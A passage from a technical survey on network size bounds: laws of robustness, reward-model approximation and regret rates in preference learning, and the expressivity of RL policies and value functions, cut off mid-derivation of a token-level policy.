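The proof is clearest when each label is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the fit has to be exact. A function f chosen before seeing the data has a mean at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry f equals that label with probability at most about exp(−d/Λ²), ignoring constants in the exponent. About half the points have that label, so the probability that f fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/Λ²).

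Rounding each of the network's weights slightly leaves about e^P noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits is at most exp(P − nd/Λ²), which is tiny unless Λ² is at least about nd/P.

Take a million points in 1,000 dimensions, so that nd is a billion. The table sets c = 1.

| P | Parameters per point | Lower bound on Λ | Distance 1/Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
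| 10⁶ | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10⁷ | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

For comparison, two random points on the unit sphere are typically 1.4 apart. Because they are so far apart, a function can reach the bound by placing a smooth bump at each training point. Each bump is as high as the point's label and falls to zero before the next point. Storing the positions and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about a billion. With only 100 million, one can first project the points onto 100 dimensions. This shrinks the distances by a factor of about 3.2, so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor.

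The law constrains only a function's maximum slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the law doesn't show that most inputs have adversarial examples nearby.

They also compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million, assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 100 million to 1 billion in robustly trained networks at the time. This prediction assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the prediction to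 about 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached.

### Beyond isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the condition on the inputs and require only that they lie in a ball of radius 1. The bound then weakens to √(n/P), so in the example above a million parameters might be enough instead of a billion. For some distributions, close to that many are enough. If the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the bumps need only about k + 1 numbers per point, though k must be at least proportional to log n to keep the points apart.

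For an arbitrary distribution, Wu and colleagues prove only that about n parameters are necessary. They point out that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. That is 20 parameters per image, far fewer than the 3,072 numbers that make up each image. But the original law would also predict this ratio if the images had an effective dimension of 20.

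Their other bound holds for any number of parameters. In d dimensions, n points in a ball can't all be much more than n^(−1/d) apart, and the noise gives neighboring points different labels. A function that fits the noise must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d). For a million points, this is about 100 when d = 3, 4 when d = 10 and 1.01 when d = 1,000, so the bound is weak for high-dimensional data.

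Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxes the original conditions one at a time.

| Extension | Lower bound on Λ | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of different distributions | uses the average isoperimetry constant instead of the worst | enough samples from the mixture |
| K outputs instead of one | at most √K times weaker | bounded outputs |
| Log-concave inputs, such as points spread evenly over a convex body | weaker by a power of log d | P at most about 61n, less a logarithmic factor |
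| Inputs from a Markov chain, where each depends on the one before | same rate | P below n/2,700 |

The restrictions in the last two rows are severe. For log-concave inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the theorem doesn't cover networks with close to nd parameters, so it doesn't show that a smooth fit needs that many. Peter proves that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable for log-concave inputs. The extension to Markov chains covers only networks with thousands of times fewer parameters than training points, and these can reduce the training error to at most slightly below the noise level.

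Peter also gives explicit constants, but they are small. In the example with a million points and a million parameters, they reduce the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant from 32 to at most about 0.03, which is too low to be a restriction in practice. The constants are not optimized, but for now the law is better evidence of how the required size scales than of the size itself.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. According to Peter, Bombari and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model that trains only the output weights on top of random features stays sensitive to small changes in its input, no matter how large the model is.

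### Robust accuracy on new inputs

The law of robustness concerns a network's fit to its training data, but users need the network to withstand small changes to new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. If an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to ρ, and the ordinary training error is R, then the training error under attack is at most (√R + Λρ)². The error on new data is at least σ², with or without an attack. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.16 and Λρ = 0.05, the error under attack is at most 0.2025 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. The guaranteed gap between these errors is largest at ρ = 0, so it comes from memorizing noise, not the attack.

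*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) finds a much larger difference between the number of parameters needed for training data and for new data, even without noise. It assumes that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2s apart. A ReLU network then needs at most about Nd parameters, the same order as in Bubeck and Sellke's law, to correctly classify N training points and everything within a fixed distance of less than s/2 from each. A robust classifier also exists for new inputs, which compares an input's distances to the two classes. This comparison has Lipschitz constant 1/s, but approximating it with a network may take a number of parameters exponential in d.

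Li and colleagues prove that a robust network can need exponential size even when a flat plane separates the classes. They take a grid of points on the plane x_d = ½, spaced at least 2s apart, move each point slightly up or down, and label it by the direction it moved. The plane classifies every point correctly, but a tiny push can carry any point across it. A robust network must give each original grid position the class of the point that moved away from it. Since the directions are arbitrary, the network must be able to label the grid in every possible way, as with the cones in an earlier section.

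For s = 0.1 and ten dimensions, the grid has 5⁹, or about two million, points. Even a network allowed to misclassify a small constant fraction of these points needs a VC dimension proportional to the number of points. Converting VC dimension to a parameter count weakens the bound to about (2s)^(−(d−1)/6). Ignoring constants, the bound is only 11 parameters for ten dimensions, but 3 × 10¹¹ for 100 and 10¹¹⁶ for 1,000.

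Li and colleagues conjecture that this limit explains why networks trained to resist attacks do much worse on new data than on their training data. The example doesn't establish that, because each grid point moved in an arbitrary direction. No learner could know the direction without seeing that point, so the training set would have to be exponentially large too. Real classes presumably have more regular shapes.

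If the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the number of parameters needed grows exponentially in k instead of d. If the attacker can move inputs by a·s, for some a < 1, the upper bound is about ((1 − a)s/√d)^(−k log d). The lower bound is about (2s√(d/k))^(−k/2). With d = 3,000 coordinates, k = 40, s = 0.03, a = ½ and all constants set to 1, the lower bound is about 500,000 parameters and the upper bound is above 10¹¹⁰⁰.

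## Network sizes prescribed for reward models

Training a reward model is much like training a classifier on pairs of responses, except that the data contain no reward scores and a policy only needs the best response to score highest. Luo and colleagues prove how quickly regret falls under these conditions, and their theorem gives an explicit width and depth for the network.

### From comparisons to scores

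The theorem assumes a finite set of responses. For each response a, the true reward r*(s, a) must be bounded and have smoothness β as a function of the prompt s on the d-dimensional unit cube. The prompts must have a probability density on the cube, which excludes prompts confined to a lower-dimensional surface. Choices may follow the Bradley–Terry model or one of several alternatives, such as the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, or models that allow ties.

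The last assumption is that people's comparisons connect the responses well enough. In a graph with one point for each response, the line between two points is weighted by the share of comparisons made between those responses. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix measures how well connected the graph is, and it must stay above some fixed positive number. If people compare all pairs of A responses equally often, this eigenvalue is 2/(A − 1). Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses, where people compare the first with the second and the second with the third t times each, but the third with the fourth only once. The fourth response's score then depends on a single choice, and the error bound gets an extra factor of about 3t.

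The proof first bounds the shortfall in log-likelihood, which is how much lower the log-likelihood of new comparisons is under a network trained on N comparisons than under the true reward. As in the first section, the bound is the sum of an estimation error and an approximation error. It includes no optimization error because the theorem assumes that training finds the best fit.

Luo and colleagues fix the width and let only the depth L grow with the amount of data N. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the estimation error grows as L/√N, and their bound on the approximation error falls as L^(−2β/d). The two bounds balance at about N^(−β/(d+2β)), when L is about N^(d/(2d+4β)). Because the log-likelihood is curved, a small shortfall in likelihood means a small squared error in the scores, provided the graph of comparisons is well connected.

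The approximation bound has the fast rate from the phase diagram. Very deep networks reach this rate by storing many values in the digits of each weight. Training that adjusts weights gradually may never find such weights, so leaving out the optimization error is a serious flaw here.

### The margin condition for preferences

A policy that picks the highest-scoring response makes costly mistakes only if the scores are wrong by a lot. If close calls are also rare, it makes few mistakes of any kind. Let p(s) be the probability that a person prefers the best response to some alternative. Luo and colleagues assume that, for every alternative,

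Pr( p(s) − ½ ≤ t ) ≤ C · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and ½.

This is Tsybakov's margin condition with q = α/(1 − α). A larger α means clearer preferences, and α = 0 means no restriction. For example, if there are two responses and p(s) is spread evenly between ½ and 1, then α = ½ and C = 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of t moves the probability away from ½ by at most t/4, so the condition also limits how often the top two scores are close.

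As for classifiers, rare close calls reduce the required network size, because less accurate scores are enough for the same regret.

For a trained model, Luo and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times V^(1/(3−2α)), where V is the mean squared error of the scores. With their bound on V, this gives the rate

regret ≈ N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))).

With ten inputs and β = 1, halving the regret takes 2³⁶ times as many comparisons when α = 0. This factor falls toward 2¹² as α approaches 1.

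Part of this slowness comes from the proof, which divides the prompts by whether the gap between the best two scores exceeds a threshold η. When the gap is larger than η, a wrong choice requires a total score error of more than η, which has probability at most about V/η². The proof then assumes that each such mistake causes the largest possible loss. But a policy loses an amount x only if its score errors add up to at least x, so large losses are rarer than small ones. Accounting for this replaces V/η² with V/η and improves the exponent of V from 1/(3 − 2α) to 1/(2 − α).

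The bound on V also shrinks slowly as N grows. In ordinary regression, where each example gives a noisy value of the function, the best possible squared error falls as N^(−2β/(d+2β)), which has twice the exponent. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves the same rate for pairs when each input has a numerical label and the network predicts the difference between two labels. Luo and colleagues get only half this exponent because they bound the random fluctuations for all networks of the chosen size at once. Sharper proofs use the fact that these fluctuations are smaller for networks close to the true function.

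The table shows how many times as many comparisons it takes to halve the regret, for ten inputs and β = 1.

| α | Luo and colleagues' bound | With the better exponent of V | With the optimal rate for V as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion | 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million | 2¹² = 4,096 |
| ½ | 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million | 2¹⁸ ≈ 262,000 | 2⁹ = 512 |
| near 1 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 2⁶ = 64 |

With both improvements, the figure for α = 0 is the same as the one for classifiers in the previous section.

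Values of α near 1 require unusual data. If β is at least 1, prompts are spread evenly, and the best response isn't the same for every prompt, then q can't exceed 1, as with classifiers, so α can't exceed ½.

### A worked example

Write k for β rounded down to a whole number, and let M = N^(d/(2d+4β)). The theorem prescribes

W = 114(k + 1)² d^(k+1) and L = 21(k + 1)² · M · log₂(8M), with the logarithm rounded up.

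With ten inputs, β = 1 and N = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 comparisons, k is 1, so the width is 114 · 4 · 100 = 45,600. M is 2^(140/24), or about 57, and log₂(8M) rounds up to 9, so the depth is 84 · 57 · 9, or about 43,100. The network has roughly W²L = 9 × 10¹³ parameters, or more than five billion per comparison.

Most of this size comes from rounding. If β is just below 1, k = 0, so the width drops to 1,140 and the depth to about 10,800, for a total of 14 billion parameters. Every function that satisfies the condition for β = 1 also satisfies it for β = 0.99 with a slightly larger bound, so the smaller network can approximate the same rewards at almost the same rate.

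The larger network doesn't have a useful guarantee either. Luo and colleagues take their approximation bound from Jiao, Shen, Lin and Huang, and at this size it allows a shortfall in log-likelihood of about 2,000 · κB, where B is the bound in the Hölder condition and κ is between ½ and 1 for the Bradley–Terry model. For B = 1, that is at least 1,000. But a model that gives every response a score of zero, and so predicts 50% for every comparison, has a shortfall of at most log 2, or 0.69. At the same width, and with κB = 1, the bound falls to 0.1 only at a depth of about 10²⁷. So the theorem describes how fast the error falls as data and depth grow, but its formula isn't useful for choosing a network for 16,384 comparisons.

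The growth rate is reasonable. Nagler proves that, in ordinary regression, ReLU networks reach the optimal convergence rate when W²L² log W grows as N^(d/(d+2β)). Luo and colleagues' W²L² grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, N^(d/(d+2β)) is about 3,250. With all constants set to 1, a network of width 10 and depth 4, which has 451 parameters, would be large enough. The difference between 451 and 9 × 10¹³ comes almost entirely from constants.

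### What the experiments needed

Luo and colleagues also trained reward models with the same number of inputs and comparisons. There were two possible responses, with true rewards r* and −r*, where

r*(s) = 2 sin( 4 · (w₁ sin s₁ + … + w₁₀ sin s₁₀) )

and the weights wᵢ came from a standard normal distribution. The researchers varied the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13, and trained each combination 50 times. They give a range of 64 to about 20 million parameters, although the largest combination of width and depth has about 200 million by the formula in the first section.

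Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose again for the largest ones. A broad range of intermediate widths and depths came close to the lowest regret. Two other reward functions, one built from a polynomial times a bell curve and one from sin x + sin x², gave similar results.

A small network is enough because this reward has a simple structure. It adds up ten functions of one variable and applies one more function to the sum, which is the kind of composition that Schmidt-Hieber studied. We can build such a network by hand. Nine straight pieces approximate each sin sᵢ to within 0.0013. For typical weights, the sum varies over a range of about 6.7, and 43 pieces approximate the outer sine over that range to within 0.1. The resulting network has hidden layers of 90 and 43 units, and its output is within 0.2 of the true reward everywhere. Choosing the response with the higher score then loses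 at most about 0.013 in average reward, while choosing at random loses about 1.27.

| Network | Width | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed for β = 1 | 45,600 | 43,100 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Prescribed for β just below 1 | 1,140 | 10,800 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Largest in the experiment | 4,096 | 13 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Built by hand | 90 | 2 | 4,947 |

The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem gives a size sufficient for every reward with the given smoothness, and the sine reward is far from the hardest of these to approximate. Showing that a size is necessary requires a lower bound, and the earlier lower bounds apply to reward models too. When there are two responses whose scores sum to zero, a single function determines both scores, and it can be any function in the Hölder class. Approximating all such rewards therefore takes at least as many parameters as approximating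 the whole class.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the width at 64 and the depth at 4, and made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by redrawing the probability of each choice from between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of ambiguous comparisons rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. This is good evidence that noisy labels increase regret, but weaker evidence for the formula with α, because the true rewards, and so the gaps between them, stayed the same.

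### Reward models on fixed embeddings

Luo and colleagues' coverage assumption fails for chatbots because responses are free text, and people usually compare each response with only one other. The graph of comparisons then consists of separate pairs, so its second-smallest eigenvalue is zero.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes the same difficulty in terms of the number of comparisons needed. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Public chatbot rankings don't have this problem; one used 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 models.

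The solution is to assume that the reward depends only on an embedding of the prompt and response. A fixed language model computes this embedding, which has d coordinates between 0 and 1. One network scores every embedding, so what it learns from one comparison also applies to responses with similar embeddings, even if they answer other prompts. Because the same network scores both responses in a comparison, the rate depends on d rather than 2d, the number of coordinates in the pair.

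The theorem assumes that the reward has smoothness β as a function of the embedding, and that near-certain preferences are rare:

Pr( p ≤ t ) ≤ C · t^γ for every t up to 1,

where p is the probability that a person prefers a given one of the two responses, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues' condition limits probabilities near ½, whereas this one limits probabilities near 0 and 1. Both can hold at once, for instance if people always prefer the better response with a probability between 70% and 90%.

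The error measure is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities, capped to keep it finite. For n comparisons, Sun and colleagues bound it by a constant times

L · (log n)² · n^(−(1+γ)β/((1+γ)β+d)).

If rewards are bounded, probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so γ can be 1. The exponent is then 2β/(2β + d), the same as in ordinary regression. With ten inputs and β = 1, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithms, while halving Luo and colleagues' bound on the squared error takes 4,096 times as many. The theorem also holds when training is imperfect, as long as the gap between the fit to the data and the best possible fit is no larger than about the bound itself.

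*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the longer version of the work, requires a network with depth at least proportional to log n and width at least proportional to n^(d/((1+γ)β+d)). The number of nonzero parameters must be about log n times the same power of n, and no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value. For d = 10 inputs, n = 16,384 comparisons and β = γ = 1, that power of n is again about 3,250. But the proof uses an approximation theorem by Schmidt-Hieber whose parameter count contains the factor 423(d + β + 1)^(d+3), which is about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ here.

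The rate is far worse for real embeddings. Sun and colleagues used embeddings from Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, whose internal vectors have 2,048 coordinates. With d = 2,048 and β = γ = 1, halving the bound takes about 10³⁰⁸ times as many comparisons. The theorem can explain success with such embeddings only if the reward is extremely smooth in them or has further structure that the theorem does not assume.

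Accurate probabilities don't always give accurate scores. The error in the score difference is roughly the error in the probability p divided by p(1 − p). This divisor is ¼ at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same error in probability produces an error in the score difference about 25 times as large at p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close. Luo and colleagues emphasize clear preferences, which serve a different goal. Clear preferences make it easy to identify the best response, while close comparisons are more informative about how much better it is.

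Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so they also tried a simpler method. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether that response won its comparison, and uses the log-odds as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, with responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. They simulated human annotators with existing reward models, at error rates from 5% to 38%. They then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt.

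The neural reward models were small three-layer networks on top of the Gemma embeddings. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with noisier labels. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. These experiments show that a small network can learn a useful reward from good embeddings, but not how small it can be, because they didn't vary its size. The full reward model also includes the two billion parameters that produce the embeddings.

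*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem for ReLU scores when no score fits the preferences exactly, a case discussed in a later section. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in a reward model's parameters without assuming anything about the complexity of the class of reward functions. It uses a linear approximation around the learned parameters, and its bound has no term that stays fixed as the data grow. The bound applies to a model already chosen, so it doesn't help decide how large the model should be.

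### Evaluating policies from preferences

Some methods need a reward model to estimate how good a policy is from data collected under a different policy. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for tasks with H steps and assumes that the situations and actions, described by D coordinates, lie on a smooth surface of dimension d.

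The method works backward from the last step. At each step, one ReLU network learns the reward from human choices, and a second learns the value function Q by fitting the learned reward plus the estimated value of the next step. People choose among two options and a fixed reference option, whose reward is set to zero so that the learned rewards can't all shift by a constant.

For K recorded transitions from one situation to the next and smoothness β, the value network has a depth proportional to log K and about K^(d/(2β+d)) nonzero parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If we set the constants to 1, a million transitions with d = 10 and β = 1 give about 100,000 parameters, whether the number of coordinates D is 20 or 4,096. The error from learning the values is proportional to K^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(D/K). With D = 4,096, the first term is 0.32 and the second is 0.06, so the number of coordinates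 has little effect on the error.

The bound multiplies these errors by H and by factors that measure how much the data differ from what the evaluated policy would encounter. Even when the two match, those factors equal H, so the bound grows as H². Li and colleagues also assume that, whichever network from the chosen class estimates the value of the next step, the expected value of that estimate is a smooth function of the current situation and action.

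For the preferences, Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a smooth function of a few features, which are themselves smooth functions of the situation and action. With m features and smoothness b, the error given in their discussion falls as n^(−b/(2b+2m)) for n human choices. With two features and b = 2, 100 choices would bring this error to 0.32, the same as with a million transitions. They think this explains why small sets of human feedback are enough to fine-tune large models.

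However, this rate can only hold if the features are known in advance. If the network has to learn them, the reward itself can count as the only feature, so every smooth reward has m = 1, however many dimensions it depends on. A rate based on m would then contradict the known limits on learning smooth functions. The formal theorem on policy evaluation uses the surface's dimension d in this exponent instead of m. With d = 10 and b = 2, reaching an error of 0.32 takes a million human choices instead of 100.

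## Policies and value functions

In a task with many steps, the policy has to consider where each action leads. The optimal value function V*, the total discounted reward under the best policy, satisfies

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · V*(f(s, a)) ].

Here s is the current state, and the dynamics f give the next state after action a. To look one step further ahead, we apply f once more inside V*. This repeated composition can make V* and the best policy much more complicated than r and f, just as composing a sawtooth with another tent function doubles its number of teeth.

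### An environment that shifts binary digits

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment where this happens with a single input. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1 and f(s, 1) = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1,

where "mod 1" drops the whole-number part. H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps after which discounting makes rewards unimportant. For each action, the dynamics have at most three straight pieces. The reward is 1 if s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, minus a small fee for action 1.

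In binary, doubling s moves every digit one place left and drops the first. The reward depends on the first digit, so a 1 further to the right produces a reward when it reaches the front. Action 1 also adds 1 to the H-th digit of the new state. If that digit would have been 0, it becomes 1 and produces a reward later. If it would have been 1, it becomes 0 and a 1 carries to the left. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

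For H = 10, γ is 0.9. The fee is about 0.08, and the resulting reward comes ten steps later, so its discounted value is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The fee also exceeds the gain of about 0.04 from using a carry to get a reward one step earlier. The eleventh digit alternates between 0 and 1 on intervals of length 1/2,048, so the policy has 2^(H+1) = 2,048 pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 2,047 units to have that many straight pieces. If the sign of the network's output determines the action, the action can switch within a straight piece, and 2,046 units are enough. V* is even more complicated than the policy because it is a fractal with no derivative anywhere, so no finite ReLU network equals it.

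Dong and colleagues prove that even a piecewise linear policy that earns only 92% of the optimal reward needs at least on the order of exp(cH)/H pieces, for some constant c > 0. A policy with few pieces takes the same action throughout most intervals of length 2^(−H), but the best action differs between the two halves of each interval. It also can't steer toward states where mistakes lose little reward, because the states it visits remain spread almost evenly.

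The proof assumes H > 500, so it doesn't cover the example with H = 10. For H = 501, its constants imply that a policy needs more than 10¹⁴⁴ pieces to earn 92% of the optimum. But the policy's choices then have to depend on the 502nd binary digit of the state, and a measurement error in the 152nd decimal place could change them. Even the simple policy of always taking action 0 earns 79% of the optimum for H = 10 and about 73% for very large H, so that many pieces are needed only for the remaining quarter or so.

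Dong and colleagues prove a similar theorem for policies that earn 99% of the optimum in a version with five actions and continuous dynamics, so the jumps in the dynamics are not essential. The difficulty comes from the doubling, which moves nearby states apart.

Suppose the reward is Lipschitz and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant Λ. Two states a distance δ apart are at most Λ^t · δ apart after t steps of the same actions. If γΛ < 1, the discounted differences in reward add up to at most a multiple of δ, so V* is also Lipschitz. If γΛ > 1, the same argument guarantees only smoothness β = log(1/γ)/log Λ, which is about 0.152 for γ = 0.9 and Λ = 2. By the formula ε^(−d/β), halving the error with one input then takes about 96 times as many parameters, compared with twice as many for β = 1.

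### Depth and planning

The 92% theorem rules out networks of fixed depth whose width grows only as a power of H, but not small networks whose depth grows with H. A stack of H + 1 tents computes the best policy exactly, except at the points where the action switches, if we shift the input by 2^(−(H+2)) and take action 1 whenever the output exceeds ½. The table compares this network, which has two units per layer, with fixed-depth networks of the smallest width that the piece count allows.

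| H | Pieces of the policy | Width with one hidden layer | Width with three hidden layers | Parameters of the tent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 2,046 | 12 | 67 |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1,290 | 187 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 607 |

So the policy is complicated for a shallow network but very simple for a deep one. Training may not find the deep network, however. Dong and colleagues tried networks modeled on the equation for V*, with one layer for each step, and found them hard to train even in a small environment. They also prove that a learner using a very wide network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many samples to earn more than 99% of the optimum, even if it can look up the exact value of Q at every state it visits and then chooses the network with the smallest weights that fits.

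To see whether such environments are common, they generated 1,000 at random. Each had ten steps, a reward equal to the state, and dynamics with at most four pieces. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% of the optimal policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

They then trained networks in one environment of the second kind, where the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the optimal Q about 40,000. They used DQN, a standard method that trains a network to predict Q and takes the action with the highest prediction. Even with 16,384 units in one hidden layer and a million training runs through the environment, DQN did not come close to the optimal reward. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental approximation problem. But a network of that size can easily represent a policy with 765 pieces.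 It is too small only to represent the exact Q, which DQN tries to fit but the policy doesn't require. The experiment is better evidence that DQN fails to find a good policy than that no network of this size can represent one.

Planning can reduce the size of the network needed. The agent uses the dynamics to simulate every sequence of its next k actions, adds up the rewards in each sequence, and applies the learned Q only to the final states. In the digit-shifting environment, a Q with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for the best policy. For H = 10 and k = 3, that is 256 pieces instead of 2,048, but each decision takes eight times as many simulations. In the random environment where DQN had failed, three steps of planning with learned dynamics brought its performance close to the optimum.

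Four steps of planning also improved results on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, but helped little on simpler robots. The improvement doesn't mean that the networks were too small. Dong and colleagues looked for realistic environments where even a large network could not represent the optimal Q, and found none. On the robot tasks they examined, ordinary training with enough data reached the best known performance, and planning then brought no further gain.

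### Environments built from hard problems

Counting straight pieces works only for piecewise linear functions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) instead measures complexity by the size of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates.

In Zhu and colleagues' simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the reward is 1 whenever all bits are 0. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute both the reward and the dynamics. But the agent can reach the all-zero state only if the number of ones is even, so a circuit that computes V* would determine whether that number is even or odd. In 1984, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that circuits of fixed depth cannot determine this with a number of gates that grows only as a power of n. Zhu and colleagues extend the result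 to a broad family of environments without relying on any unproved assumption.

This example is easy for ReLU networks, though, because V* depends only on the number of ones. One hidden layer with n units can add the bits and compute the value from the sum, which takes about a million parameters for a thousand bits. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to the broader family and construct environments that are hard for networks too.

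One of their environments is based on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of short conditions. The state contains the conditions, the current assignment and a step counter. At the first step, the agent can give up, which earns ½ at the end. Otherwise it sets the variables one by one and earns 1 if the final assignment satisfies every condition, and 0 if not. Checking an assignment and changing one variable are easy, so the reward and the dynamics have small circuits of fixed depth. But the best first action is to continue if a satisfying assignment exists and to give up if none does. Computing the optimal policy or the optimal value is therefore NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

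In another environment, the state contains a Boolean circuit with n gates and a list of the outputs computed so far. At each step, the agent picks a gate, and the environment computes the gate's output if its inputs are known. The reward is 1 once the circuit's final output is known to be 1. A good policy can pick the gates in order without predicting the final output. The value function has to predict it, which means evaluating the whole circuit. This problem is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and researchers widely believe that parallel computation can't speed it up much.

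| Environment | Reward and dynamics | Optimal policy | Optimal value | Hard for fixed-depth networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping pairs of bits | easy | easy | hard for fixed-depth circuits | no |
| 3-SAT | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete | yes, if TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Evaluating a circuit | easy | easy | P-complete | value only, if TC⁰ ≠ P |

The completeness results are proved, but the conclusions about networks in the last two rows depend on conjectures. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when they also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. ReLU networks of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve only problems in this class if their numbers have about log n bits. Most experts believe that TC⁰ contains neither all of P nor all of NP, but nobody has proved it. Feng and Zhong extend the results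 to transformers with a fixed number of layers, under the same assumptions. The limit applies to a single pass through the network, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

More depth helps in the circuit environment, where a network with enough layers can evaluate the circuit gate by gate, so polynomial size is enough for the value function. More depth probably doesn't help in the 3-SAT environment, because a polynomial-size network of any depth that solved 3-SAT would mean that polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, which few experts believe. But NP-completeness is a worst-case property, so a small network might still do well on typical lists of conditions. A policy that always gives up also earns at least half of the optimum.

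The order in the table, with the environment's rules easiest and the value hardest, doesn't always hold. If the reward is always zero, the value is zero and every policy is optimal, however complicated the dynamics are. Dong and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which part of the state changes in a complicated way but doesn't affect the reward. Part of the order does hold more generally. Feng and Zhong prove that, when states are bit strings and there are not too many actions, the optimal policy is never much harder to compute than the optimal Q, because comparing Q-values gives the best action.

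Both teams also tested this order on simulated robots. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on five robots, then fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units in their main comparison, to the reward, the dynamics and the learned Q. The relative error was always largest for Q. Feng and Zhong used four robots, several network sizes and up to 300,000 data points. In every case, the error was largest for Q, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the reward and the dynamics.

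These comparisons probably favor the dynamics. A robot's next state is usually close to its current one, so a network that merely copies its input may have a fairly low error. The errors also include whatever training failed to fit, so a better set of weights may exist.

### From complete responses to tokens

A chatbot faces a problem with many steps even when the reward comes only at the end, because it produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually also penalize its policy π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically the model before preference training. For a prompt s, the policy should then maximize

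E[ r(s, a) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over responses a drawn from π, and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s, a)/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

τ log Z(s) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the optimal policy.

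For complete responses, this policy is hardly more complicated than the reward. To find how much more likely one response is than another, we only need their rewards and their probabilities under π_ref. To generate a response, however, the policy needs the probability of each next token z after the text x so far. This is the total probability of all responses that begin with x followed by z, divided by the total for all responses that begin with x. Working it out gives

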